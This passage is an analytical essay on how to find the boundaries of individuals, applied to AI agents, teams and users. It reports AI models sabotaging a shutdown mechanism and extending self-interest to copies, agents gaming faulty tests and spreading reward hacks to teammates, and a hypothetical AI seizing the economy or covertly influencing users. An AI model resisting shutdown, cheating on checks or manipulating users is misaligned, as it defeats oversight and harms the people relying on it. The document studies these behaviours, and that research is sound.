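Physicists have had a similar argument about coarse-graining. In an analogy from J. Willard Gibbs, a drop of ink in a glass of water stretches into ever finer threads. The ink's volume stays the same, but someone who divides the glass into small boxes and records only the average in each will find that the ink spreads evenly. Critics object that no law fixes the size of the boxes, so the spreading reflects a human choice. Robertson rejects the common defence that the boxes match the precision of our instruments, because physicists do not consult their instruments when they choose what to average,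 and better microscopes would probably not change their choice.

Robertson instead proposes a test that a coarse-graining can fail. An investigator can follow every detail and average at the end, or average at every step and follow only the averages. If both methods give the same answer, the discarded details make no difference to the coarse description, which then has its own laws. The average position of everyone in Cambridge is easy to define, but it would be useless if predicting it required following each person.

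Whether the two routes agree is a fact about the system, so this test answers the objection that any choice is acceptable. But more than one choice can pass. In the world of two permanent bits, x, y and x XOR y all pass, and the test does not rank them.

### Can natural selection make the choice?

Krakauer and his co-author Jessica Flack hope for a more objective way to identify biological units. According to Quanta Magazine, Krakauer wants it to be more natural and based on the system's intrinsic dynamics. Krakauer and colleagues consider whether people call ant colonies, viruses and even humans individuals only because human perception favours certain kinds of aggregate. They suggest that natural selection may instead separate organism from environment, much as the eye separates a figure from its background. Selection might then act on individuals that people find hard to detect, in which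 case facts about individuals would not depend on anyone noticing them.

Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, gives a mechanism for this idea. In her example, a macaque that expects to lose to another after repeated fights signals subordination to it in peaceful moments. The signal summarises many fights, and the network of signals summarises the group's opinion of who can win. This network changes more slowly than the fights, and the monkeys adjust their behaviour to it. For example, those that the group regards as exceptionally powerful can break up other monkeys' fights without being challenged. The monkeys would use these summaries even if no biologist were watching, so a biologist has a reason to use them that does not depend on human perception.

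The main objection is that selection may not supply a unique scale. Suppose one group of cells produces eight new cells, which form two new groups. Another group produces six new cells, which form three new groups. The first group is more successful if we count cells, and the second if we count groups. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that in such cases selection on groups can be objectively independent of selection on cells. Bourrat replies that the apparent independence comes from measuring success in producing cells and success in producing groups in different environments.

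The mathematics of selection does not settle the matter either. The Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes, has a version for several levels of selection, but someone must first sort the population into groups. Bourrat points out that this sorting can be arbitrary and that the equation cannot justify it. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that their own theory could supply the groups, but if that theory relies on selection for its coarse-graining, the reasoning is circular.

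The best reply is that selection is a process in which some colonies survive and others die, however anyone measures them. This is right, but selection can act on genes, cells and colonies at the same time, and Krakauer and colleagues accept that individuals can be nested. Selection could therefore justify several scales without choosing one. It also helps less with tornadoes, which the theory includes but which do not reproduce. Rajpal and colleagues mention selection for persistence as a possible explanation of informational individuals. That would cover tornadoes, but it would apply even better to rocks, which last longer.

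Flack also acknowledges that animals and cells make mistakes, have limited data and may summarise the same events differently, so it is unclear whether a "correct" coarse-graining exists for them. The strong form of her idea requires nearly all the components to use the summary and largely agree about it. Investigators can test whether they do, but Flack leaves open what the natural scales of living systems are.

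### Useful to whom?

Bourrat considers it a strength that the theory requires no metaphysical commitments. On this reading, levels are levels of description, and no single one is the level of individuality. The claim that a new individual has emerged means that a coarser description now predicts well. This reading is more modest than Krakauer's stated aim, and it removes the need to explain how a new kind of thing comes into existence.

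The two readings lead to different interpretations of results from the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*. *Community First Theory* reports that 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings early on, and that 27% had become informationally closed by the time the community had eight cells. It concludes that forming a community generates individuality. If levels are only levels of description, the results mean that more of the cells became predictable from their own states.

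In an earlier paper, Bourrat proposes a test much like Robertson's. Three neighbouring cells that swim in directions of 200°, 220° and 240° have an average direction of 220°, which is within 20° of each cell's own direction. Cells swimming at 80°, 240° and 350° have an average of about 223°, which is wrong by up to 143°. It makes sense to treat the first three cells as one larger thing, but not the second three. The second average also depends on where zero is placed. Measuring the angles from a different zero could change it to 103° or 343° on the original scale, while the first average would stay at 220° unless the new zero fell between the cells' own directions.

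A good summary also reduces the computation needed for prediction. If following one object for one step takes one operation, an investigator with 100 operations can follow ten cells for 10 steps or two groups for 50. An investigator with 500 operations could follow all ten cells for 50 steps and would not need the groups. One objection is therefore that usefulness depends on who is predicting, and it would be odd if a group stopped being an individual because the investigator had a faster computer.

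The objection succeeds if being an individual means being useful to a particular person, but not if it means that the summary predicts well, since the cells swim in similar directions whether or not anyone needs to save effort. Bourrat's account contains both ideas, because an observer decides how much error is tolerable but not how much error there is. He calls the resulting status "quasi-ontological", meaning that in some contexts we are justified in treating the group as if it were a separate thing, although it contains nothing beyond its cells.

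Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, separates the two ideas more clearly. He considers pictures of 900 black or white dots, made by printing vertical bars and then adding noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits to record which ones, plus a short description of the bars. If half are wrong, recording which ones takes 900 bits by itself, and the bars have disappeared. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that already existed but that we had missed.

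The Game of Life, a cellular automaton, contains patterns that look more like individuals. A "glider" is a group of five "on" cells. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell away diagonally, so the glider travels across a grid of fixed cells. Someone who tracks the glider can predict its future without calculating each cell, unless another object gets in the way.

Different real patterns in the same data can compete. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and Brown uses a complicated pattern with less noise. Both can get rich, though they may disagree about which dots are noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different units. Dennett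 says his case is different because Jones and Brown sometimes make conflicting predictions. Rival choices of variables or time step are often more like Dennett's case, because each can pick out a different individual and leave the rest as noise.

Dennett also cites an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks single insects, while an anteater responds to the average over an area full of ants. The bird's success does not show that the anteater is wrong. Different descriptions suit different animals, but the animal does not decide whether its description works. Astrology fails by the same standard because, as Dennett remarks, nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

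Dennett's standard is a test of whether a pattern exists, so a theory of individuals can add further conditions, such as persistence or a causal contribution to its own future. This answers the objection that the standard is too permissive because permanent bits, rocks and x XOR y all allow short descriptions. Dennett's position seems the most defensible of the four. On this view, individuality is relative but not arbitrary, and there can be many facts about individuals even if there is no single correct list of them.

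### When many choices agree

If several descriptions can be equally good, a boundary that appears under many of them deserves more confidence. Bourrat recommends checking many traits, because an individual should hold together in more than one respect, and repeating the analysis with longer and shorter time steps.

Agreement between analyses is weaker evidence if they share a bias, though. If ten analyses each have a 30% chance of reporting the same non-existent boundary, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten report it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared bias makes all ten report it, the chance that they all do so is at least 5%, and a hundred more analyses with the same bias would not bring it below 5%. Agreement could then multiply the odds that the boundary is real by at most 20.

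The bias can come from the environment. Bourrat imagines separate cells swimming towards patches of food. Neighbouring cells head in the same direction, so they look like parts of one organism. Measuring their speed as well might not expose the error, because the food could influence both speed and direction. A different stimulus might expose it, and Bourrat suggests testing whether the grouping still predicts well in every state of the environment.

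Agreement can also come from what the observers have in common. Dennett notes that people spot a pattern's symmetry at once if its axis is vertical, but often miss it when the picture is rotated by a few degrees. Biologists who all work from images may agree because they have similar eyes. Their result would then be objective in the weaker sense but not the stronger one. Changing the instrument, the kind of variable or the experimental conditions is therefore more informative than asking another biologist to look at the same pictures. For example, ten analyses that all record position will tend to favour compact bodies, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether scattered ants form a colony.

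## Where is the boundary of an AI system?

Ants have bodies that a biologist can count, but the parts of a system built on a language model are numbers and text, which computers can copy, move and delete. A language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each token. Each new token takes one run of the network, called a *forward pass*.

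Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. The user accepts, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. The copies work with another company's model, some small open-source models and an outside mapping service, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. To decide which AI the law should hold responsible, Arbel and colleagues need to know how many AIs there are. The answer depends on whether one counts copies, companies or shared goals. Hardware doesn't help, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

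The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that what a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds this question interesting but unproductive.

A boundary measure can compare such candidates only after an investigator has specified a state, an environment and a time step for each.

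| Candidate | State | Environment | Natural time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training has set | Training data and the training program | One training run |
| One forward pass | Activity inside the network | The text so far and the weights | One token |
| One conversation | The text so far | The user and the weights | One token or one turn |
| An agent with memory and tools | The text, stored notes and open files | The user, websites and outside services | One action or one task |
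| A team of agents | The states of all its members and their shared records | Users and whoever checks the work | One round or one task |
| The whole service | The weights, all open conversations and all stored notes | Users and developers | One day or one new model |

A conversation scores high on A\* simply because it keeps its earlier text. Each new state is the old text plus another token, so A\* is as high as the entropy of the old text allows. The same is true of a file to which a computer keeps adding random letters. Bourrat's causal correction does not remove this effect, because if an experimenter edits an early sentence, the edit is still there at the next step. If an investigator recorded only the latest message, A\* would instead depend on what the model writes.

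A forward pass has a different problem. Software usually stores some of the network's intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. If the text counts as environment, the stored results have a high A\* and an A of 0 for anyone who knows the weights. The bit that copies a slowly changing environment also has a high A\* and an A of 0.

The ranking also depends on the time step. Suppose a conversation contains 1,000 bits, an agent's file of notes contains 100 bits, and the weights contain 2 bits because they are one of four equally likely versions. Each task starts a new conversation, the operator wipes the notes after each project, and the new contents are unrelated to the old. The table gives A\* in bits.

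| Time step | Conversation | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn within a task | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| One task within a project | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| One project | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each candidate ranks first at one of the three steps. Using the share of the maximum instead would produce a three-way tie at one turn. The weights never vary in a record of a single deployment, so their A\* is 0 at every step.

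### What an investigator can record

Some of this work is much easier than in biology. Unlike a biologist studying an ant colony, anyone who has a language model's weights can record every internal state, replay a run with the same random numbers, and change one internal value while leaving the rest alone.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that uses this access. The researchers recorded the activity of *attention heads*, components that combine information from different parts of the text, at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much of the predictive information was redundant and how much was synergistic, meaning available only from the two together. Redundancy dominated in the early and late layers, and synergy in the middle ones. Untrained networks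 with random weights lacked this synergistic core. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

This is good evidence of organisation inside the models, but the researchers chose heads as the parts and reduced each head's output to a single number, its magnitude. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that a part could also be a neuron or a whole layer, and that the choice of parts, target and timescale is "not given by the theory". It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers found similar signs of synergy when they used larger components called experts.

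The number of variables is a serious obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, represents each token by 4,096 numbers in every layer. Even if each number could take only two values, one layer would have about 10¹²³³ possible states for each token. According to Riedl and Rosas, a full decomposition into unique, redundant and synergistic information is already intractable for six variables, so studies of this kind work with pairs.

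Outside services cause another difficulty, because their operators may keep no records or refuse to share them. In the story about the home network, the small models no longer exist by the time anyone investigates, and the mapping service's operator maintains that the service only passes on its users' data. An investigator with a perfect record of the assistant would still miss some causes of its behaviour.

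A subtler problem is that a computer program may contain no randomness of its own. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* calculates A for simulated agents, using the recent states of an agent's sensors in place of the environment. For a deterministic agent, the formula reduces to

A = H(agent's present state | recent sensor states)

Suppose an agent's only memory is a bit that flips whenever its sensor reads 1, and the readings are fair coin tosses. A is 1 bit for an observer who knows the last ten readings but not the bit's earlier value, and 0 for one who knows the starting value and every reading since.

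A language model without random sampling is in the same position. Its weights and inputs determine everything it does, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. A researcher who tests such a model on ten equally likely prompts cannot find an A\* above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at any step, however much the model could remember. With 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 10 bits. Operators usually add random sampling, but the random numbers come from another program, and someone has to decide whether that program is inside the system.

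### Two copies that never communicate

Suppose a company runs two copies of one model on separate machines and asks both the same yes-or-no question. Each copy independently answers yes or no with equal probability. If an investigator treats the weights as fixed, knowing one copy's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so the two answers share 0 bits of information.

Now suppose the company has installed one of two equally likely models on both machines, and the investigator does not know which. One model always answers yes and the other always answers no. The investigator can then work out either copy's answer from the other's, so the two answers share 1 bit. If each model gave its usual answer only 90% of the time, they would share 0.320 bits.

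Asking more questions cannot raise the shared information above the investigator's uncertainty about the model, which is 1 bit for two equally likely models and about 10 bits for 1,000. The choice of question needs the same care as the choice of model, because it can also produce shared information. If the weights are fixed and the model always answers a given question the same way, two copies that receive the same randomly chosen question can share 1 bit.

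Whether the copies look like one individual therefore depends on the probability model. If each copy repeats its answer at every step, the pair has an A\* of 1 bit for the investigator who is unsure of the model and 0 for one who knows it. Even the score of 1 bit is weak support for treating the pair as one individual, because either copy alone also scores 1 bit, so dividing by size favours the single copy. Of the three versions of integrated information compared earlier, only the one based on mutual information gives the pair a score above 0. Riedl and Rosas require synergy before they call a system more than its parts, and perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information.

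Both probability models are useful. A customer who doesn't know which AI model a company runs should treat a mistake by one copy as evidence about the other. Correcting one copy's answer won't correct the other's, so an engineer predicting the effect of a correction should treat the copies as separate.

Arbel and colleagues would treat entities, including copies of a model, as one agent if they pursue the same coherent goals. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. This inference is uncertain because the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more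 final, which could have increased resistance by itself.

### Ten agents and one number

Agents that do affect one another provide a better test of whether a team is a unit. Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

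Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. *Plain* groups received only the game's instructions. In *persona* groups, each agent also received an invented character. In *theory-of-mind* groups, the agents received characters and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

One of the measures compares the whole group with its members. Let V be the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, and let Xₖ be how far agent k's guess is above or below an equal share of the target. Riedl sorted each quantity into high and low values and calculated

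I(Vₙ₊₁; Vₙ) − Σ I(Vₙ₊₁; Xₖ,ₙ)

where the sum runs over the ten agents. The first term is A\* for the group's error. A positive result means that the error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. But the sum counts redundant information repeatedly. If ten agents moved in perfect unison and the error alternated between high and low, every term would be 1 bit and the result would be −9.

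A second measure is synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from both present guesses together. Riedl calculated it for every pair, using Williams and Beer's definition, and took the median for the group.

For comparison, Riedl shuffled guesses among agents within each round, which removes stable roles, and rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts longer coordination. He also subtracted either each agent's linear trend over time or the behaviour of simulated agents that each followed a simple search rule without coordinating.

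On the first measure, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But the combined evidence from all the groups was highly significant, and the typical score was higher than for shuffled data in all three conditions. On the second measure, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups had p-values below 0.05.

These results depend on how the analysis corrects for shared trends. Riedl recalculated the second measure using three levels per guess instead of two. The table gives the p-values for synergy above the shuffled level.

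| What the analysis removes | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of agents that do not coordinate | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two corrections lead to opposite conclusions about which groups coordinate. Riedl prefers the second because it removes the effect of agents separately following the same feedback. That is a good reason, since the feedback is a common cause of all ten guesses. But with the second correction, there is modest evidence of synergy in only one condition.

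Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and found a value above the shuffled level only in theory-of-mind groups (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), which supports the view that these groups are different. Three agents predicted almost no better than the best pair among them, so the coordination consists mainly of agents aligning with the total. Despite this coordination, success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

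Riedl also tested four other models. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents solved 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the condition, and groups of the three larger models solved 51% to 75%. Pairwise synergy was significant in all three conditions for Qwen3, in two for Gemini 2.0 Flash and in one for Llama-3.1-70B.

Riedl fixed the boundary of each group from the start by deciding which ten agents played together, so the study tests whether a given group has joint structure. A search for the boundary would also have to score sets that mix agents from separate games and show that the real groups score higher.

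### A cheat that spreads

An experimenter can measure influence between agents more directly by planting a message and observing the response. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

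In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Vaid planted real cheats in this record and changed one feature at a time. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models that were not given the experimental condition then checked them.

Vaid reports cheating rates and odds ratios, not information in bits. But the cheating rates are enough to calculate Ay and Polani's information flow from the record to the agent when an experimenter plants one accepted cheat in half of the records and none in the rest.

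| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat | Information flow, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.49 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 0.27 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 0.13 |

Each percentage comes from 78 agents, so the estimation bias is only about 0.005 bits. The flow is largest for gpt-4.1, even though gpt-5.6-luna cheated more in both conditions. This is because the flow measures how much the behaviour depends on the record, not how bad the behaviour is. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so its flow was 0.

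The planted cheats also help compare two candidate boundaries, the conversation and the agent with notes. Vaid gave agents a first problem, with or without an accepted cheat in view, and then a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen a cheat cheated on it, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The flow from the first problem to the second is 0.107 bits through the conversation and 0.004 bits through the notes, and the latter is too small to distinguish from chance. At a time step of one problem, the effect of seeing a cheat persisted in the conversation but was nearly lost at the handover.

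The way the record described a cheat also affected how often agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Vaid also measured the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0 represents an agent working alone and 1 represents an agent told that cheating is allowed. Seeing an accepted cheat gave a score of 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without labels gave 0.35. Vaid could measure this because the model's weights are public, whereas the larger commercial models were available only through their companies' interfaces.

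In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records, because Vaid did not assign the later cheaters to their positions. Neighbours may also have had other things in common, such as seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

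These experiments are strong evidence that influence crosses the boundary around a single agent. But to count as an individual, the team would also have to carry information about itself forward in time in a way that its members do not.

### Boundaries supplied in advance

No published study appears to have calculated where a deployed AI agent ends by comparing many possible boundaries. Formal work on artificial agents usually starts with a given boundary. For example, *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places an agent inside a world that follows local rules, such as the Game of Life. It defines a *boundaried Markov process* as a chosen set of cells plus a boundary, made up of the surrounding cells that affect the set. The boundary must include enough cells to determine, together with the chosen set, the set's state after k steps.

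For a single cell in the Game of Life, the boundary one step ahead is its 8 neighbours. Two steps ahead it is 24 cells, because the neighbours' own neighbours also matter, and ten steps ahead it is 440. The rule and the time step therefore determine the size of the boundary, but they don't determine which cells to surround. Every finite set of cells has such a boundary, whether it contains a working computer or is a random patch of the grid.

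Lewandowski and colleagues then define an agent by naming its input, output and internal cells. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells for some number of steps, the agent faces a standard reinforcement learning problem in which it sees only part of its environment. They also prove that the agent's finite internal state limits what it can do, which is what their theory is meant to show.

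They then measure the agent's *interactivity*, which is how much knowing its past inputs and outputs shortens the shortest program for its future ones. This resembles A\* applied to the agent's inputs and outputs, with algorithmic information in place of entropy. In tests with an approximation based on prediction errors, networks built only from linear layers sustained their interactivity, while networks with a common nonlinear component did not. The tests compared learning methods within a boundary that the researchers had already drawn.

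*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also takes the set of actions and observations as given, and defines separate predictive models for the agent, its environment and the two together.

Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to set the boundary, through an "algorithmic corporation" owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could own property and be sued, and it would need a secure digital certificate to make a contract or spend money. The AI managers would have a reason to share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, because others could waste the corporation's money and computing power. Corporations whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of both. The legal boundary could therefore come to surround a group of systems with common goals, and an investigator could test whether it had. The proposal's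 weak point is behaviour that needs no certificate, such as using a neighbour's poorly protected network.

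## Where is the boundary of a person who uses or is affected by AI?

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect people's boundaries, which they define as limits on the flow of information and control between a person and the rest of the world. An engineer could state such limits without first working out everything people value. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) gives the most detailed definition, which divides the world into four parts. The *viscera*, V, are the inside of a living system, such as a person's thoughts and organs. The *active boundary*, A, is what the viscera mostly control, such as speech and movement. The *passive boundary*, P, is what the environment mostly controls, such as what the eyes register. The *environment*, E, is everything else.

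Critch then defines two kinds of leak:

infiltration = I(Vₙ₊₁, Aₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Vₙ, Aₙ, Pₙ)

exfiltration = I(Pₙ₊₁, Eₙ₊₁; Vₙ | Aₙ, Pₙ, Eₙ)

Critch summarises infiltration and exfiltration over time, for example by their average or maximum. Infiltration is the environmental measure, nC, with the state of the senses as an extra condition. It is 0 if the environment affects a person only through the senses. Exfiltration is 0 if the person's inside affects the world only through actions. When both are small, Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", because influence enters through the senses, P, and leaves through actions, A.

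A living system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Critch represents these decisions by a *decision rule*, which gives the probabilities of the next V and A from the present V, A and P. A rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is 0. The rule also determines which crossings are violations. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens in accordance with its own rule, the exchange crosses both boundaries without violating either.

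Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, uses a simpler definition, in which any infiltration across a human's Markov blanket is a violation. A virus that gets past the body's defences is an example of infiltration, and mind-reading is an example of exfiltration. Lakin suggests that an AI might locate the blankets by causal discovery, perhaps with Kenton and colleagues' procedure.

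### Boundaries in a safety plan

The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) wants to use boundaries in his Open Agency Architecture. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the plan would keep a superintelligent AI in a box and release only its plans for limited tasks, after checking them against a formal model of the world. Dalrymple hopes there is a list of features that people can understand, mostly boundary violations, and that keeping them all near 0 would make a catastrophe for humanity unlikely. The list would cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer. Cancer develops inside a person's boundary, so treating it could itself mean crossing that boundary.

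In Lakin and davidad's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that clean air and water would need separate rules. He also notes that an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from cutting a patient who had consented, so he hopes that Critch can formalise "boundary protocols", which would let people permit a boundary crossing.

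A commenter on Lakin's compilation raises a harder case, in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run the economy themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The AI never enters anyone's body or mind. Lakin replies that this would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised its support. That seems right, but the wrong would then be breaking an agreement, and neither formula refers to agreements.

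### The grasshopper

Living things move, which would make it hard to use Markov blankets as their boundaries even if the general dispute over whether they have such blankets were settled. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary that Lakin wrote and Demski commented on, imagines a model whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time. A grasshopper may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it must either include some empty air or miss some of the grasshopper. After ten equal hops along a line, the grasshopper could be in any of 11 places, so a blanket certain to contain it would also contain ten patches of air.

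A commenter on Lakin's post replied that this argument works only against blankets that are fixed cuts through a network. A blanket can be any variable that makes inside and outside independent, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Lakin removed the criticism from the main post after Demski changed his view. Another commenter proposed treating position as one of the grasshopper's properties, and Lakin asked how an AI would find those properties. This is a good question, because defining a variable for the grasshopper's skin requires identifying the grasshopper first. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow a moving object, but it assumes that the blanket exists.

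Moving blankets may therefore still be possible, but Demski's objection shows that the definition alone won't locate them. This matters less for people than for grasshoppers, since an AI can find a person by ordinary means, such as a camera or a name, but it is harder to decide what counts as inside that person.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant admired Critch's post but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, because both sides or neither may control some of it, as with a hand in the middle of a handshake. Critch answered that one could split the boundary into very small features and assign each to the side with more control over it.

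### A user who follows the assistant

Suppose a user holds a yes-or-no opinion and consults an AI assistant at every step. With probability q the user adopts the assistant's answer, and otherwise they keep their own opinion. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independent of earlier answers and of the user's opinion. The user's initial opinion is also equally likely to be yes or no. The opinion then changes with probability q/2 at each step, because on average half of the adopted answers match the user's current opinion. The table gives the measures in bits.

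| q | A\* of the user | nC of the user | A\* of user and assistant together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, a user's individuality is perfect if they ignore the assistant and very low if they follow it nine times in ten. An AI that protected whatever scored as an individual would therefore give the least protection to the people it influenced most, and it could remove someone's protection by influencing them more. Dividing the score by the number of variables doesn't fix this, because at q = 0.9 the user and assistant together score 0.383 per variable, far more than the user alone.

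The score can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the assistant always gives the same user the same answer, and half of users get yes and half get no. If users always copy their answers, their opinions never change after the first step, so A\* across users is 1 bit. Complete dependence on a consistent assistant therefore gets the same score as complete independence. Bourrat's causal version, Â, would be 0 for the dependent users, but calculating it would require someone to set people's opinions from outside.

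Critch's measure of infiltration has the advantage of not depending on how well the person scores as an individual. But if the user reads the assistant's answer on a screen, the answer enters through the eyes, which are part of P. Once P is known, E adds nothing to the prediction of what the user will think next, so infiltration is 0 for every value of q. The measure therefore misses even total deference (q = 1), although it would detect a device that bypassed the senses and only rarely changed the user's opinion. If the device replaced the opinion with a random one at one step in a hundred, infiltration would be 0.005 bits. A commenter on Lakin's post made the same objection, saying that it helps little to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your normal inputs.

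Critch's decision rule offers a partial answer. If months of AI use raise q from 0 to 0.9, the rule that described the user at the start no longer does. This change shows that something has influenced the user, but someone must still judge whether the influence was legitimate. An investigator could count the change as damage, though a good teacher also changes how a pupil responds to evidence.

The result also depends on the probability model. If a poison enters everyone's body in every history the model allows, its presence is certain and therefore contributes nothing to infiltration. An investigator would have to include histories without the poison to detect the harm.

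### Limiting the measured flow

A stricter rule could limit all the information that flows from an AI to a person, including what arrives through the senses. This would mainly restrict harmless help, because a page of cooking instructions may contain a thousand bits, while a lie that decides someone's vote may need only one.

Welcome and unwelcome influence can also be equal in size. Suppose a traveller always follows an assistant's advice on which of two trains to take, and each train is the right one half the time. Whether the assistant honestly names the right train or dishonestly names the wrong one, 1 bit passes from the assistant to the traveller.

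Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version for information flowing the other way, from a person's goals to outcomes. In their smallest example, a person has one of two goals. A working interface achieves the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise produces a neutral failure. The outcome reveals the goal unless the interface fails, so goal and outcome share 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface to swap the two results, goal and outcome still share 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. No function of this shared information can therefore guarantee that people achieve their goals.

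Requiring an AI to *maximise* people's influence has a similar flaw. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways for a machine to respond to a person over three steps. In the first, the person can flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step, which gives 8³ histories, or 9 bits of potential influence. In the second, the person can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A machine that maximised potential influence would offer the switches, although they serve none of the person's goals.

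A limit on each channel can also miss influence that two channels carry together. Suppose a company controls both a person's news feed and their assistant, and the person says yes exactly when the headline and the assistant's reply agree. The company tosses a coin to pick the headline, then chooses a reply that agrees or disagrees with it, depending on the answer it wants. The headline alone shares 0 bits of information with the person's answer, and so does the reply alone, but the two together determine the answer completely. An inspector would therefore have to test channels in combination as well as one at a time.

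Training an AI to keep a measured flow low adds another risk. If the measure covers only the words of the AI's replies, training can reward it for influencing the user through the timing of replies, the order in which options appear, or messages to the user's friends. The measured flow would fall while the total influence stayed the same. A measure that is useful for diagnosis may therefore fail as a training target. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their quantities is by itself a safe objective for an AI.

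### What the records leave out

Calculating infiltration requires a record of V, which for a person includes thoughts and memories, but a company's logs contain only what the user typed, clicked and saw. Leaving out memory can make infiltration appear where there is none. Suppose someone reads a weather forecast in the evening and takes an umbrella in the morning. If the record omits the memory of the forecast, the morning's rain appears to influence the choice of umbrella directly, even if the person has not yet looked outside.

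A device that read people's thoughts to check more thoroughly for infiltration would cause exfiltration, as Critch defines it, because information would pass from V into the environment without going through their actions. This would violate their boundary unless they agreed to it.

There are no logs for many of the people AI affects. If a manager uses an assistant to rank job applicants, an applicant may be rejected without interacting with the assistant or knowing that it exists. The company that runs the assistant can study the manager's conversation, but it has no record of what the applicant wanted or did next.

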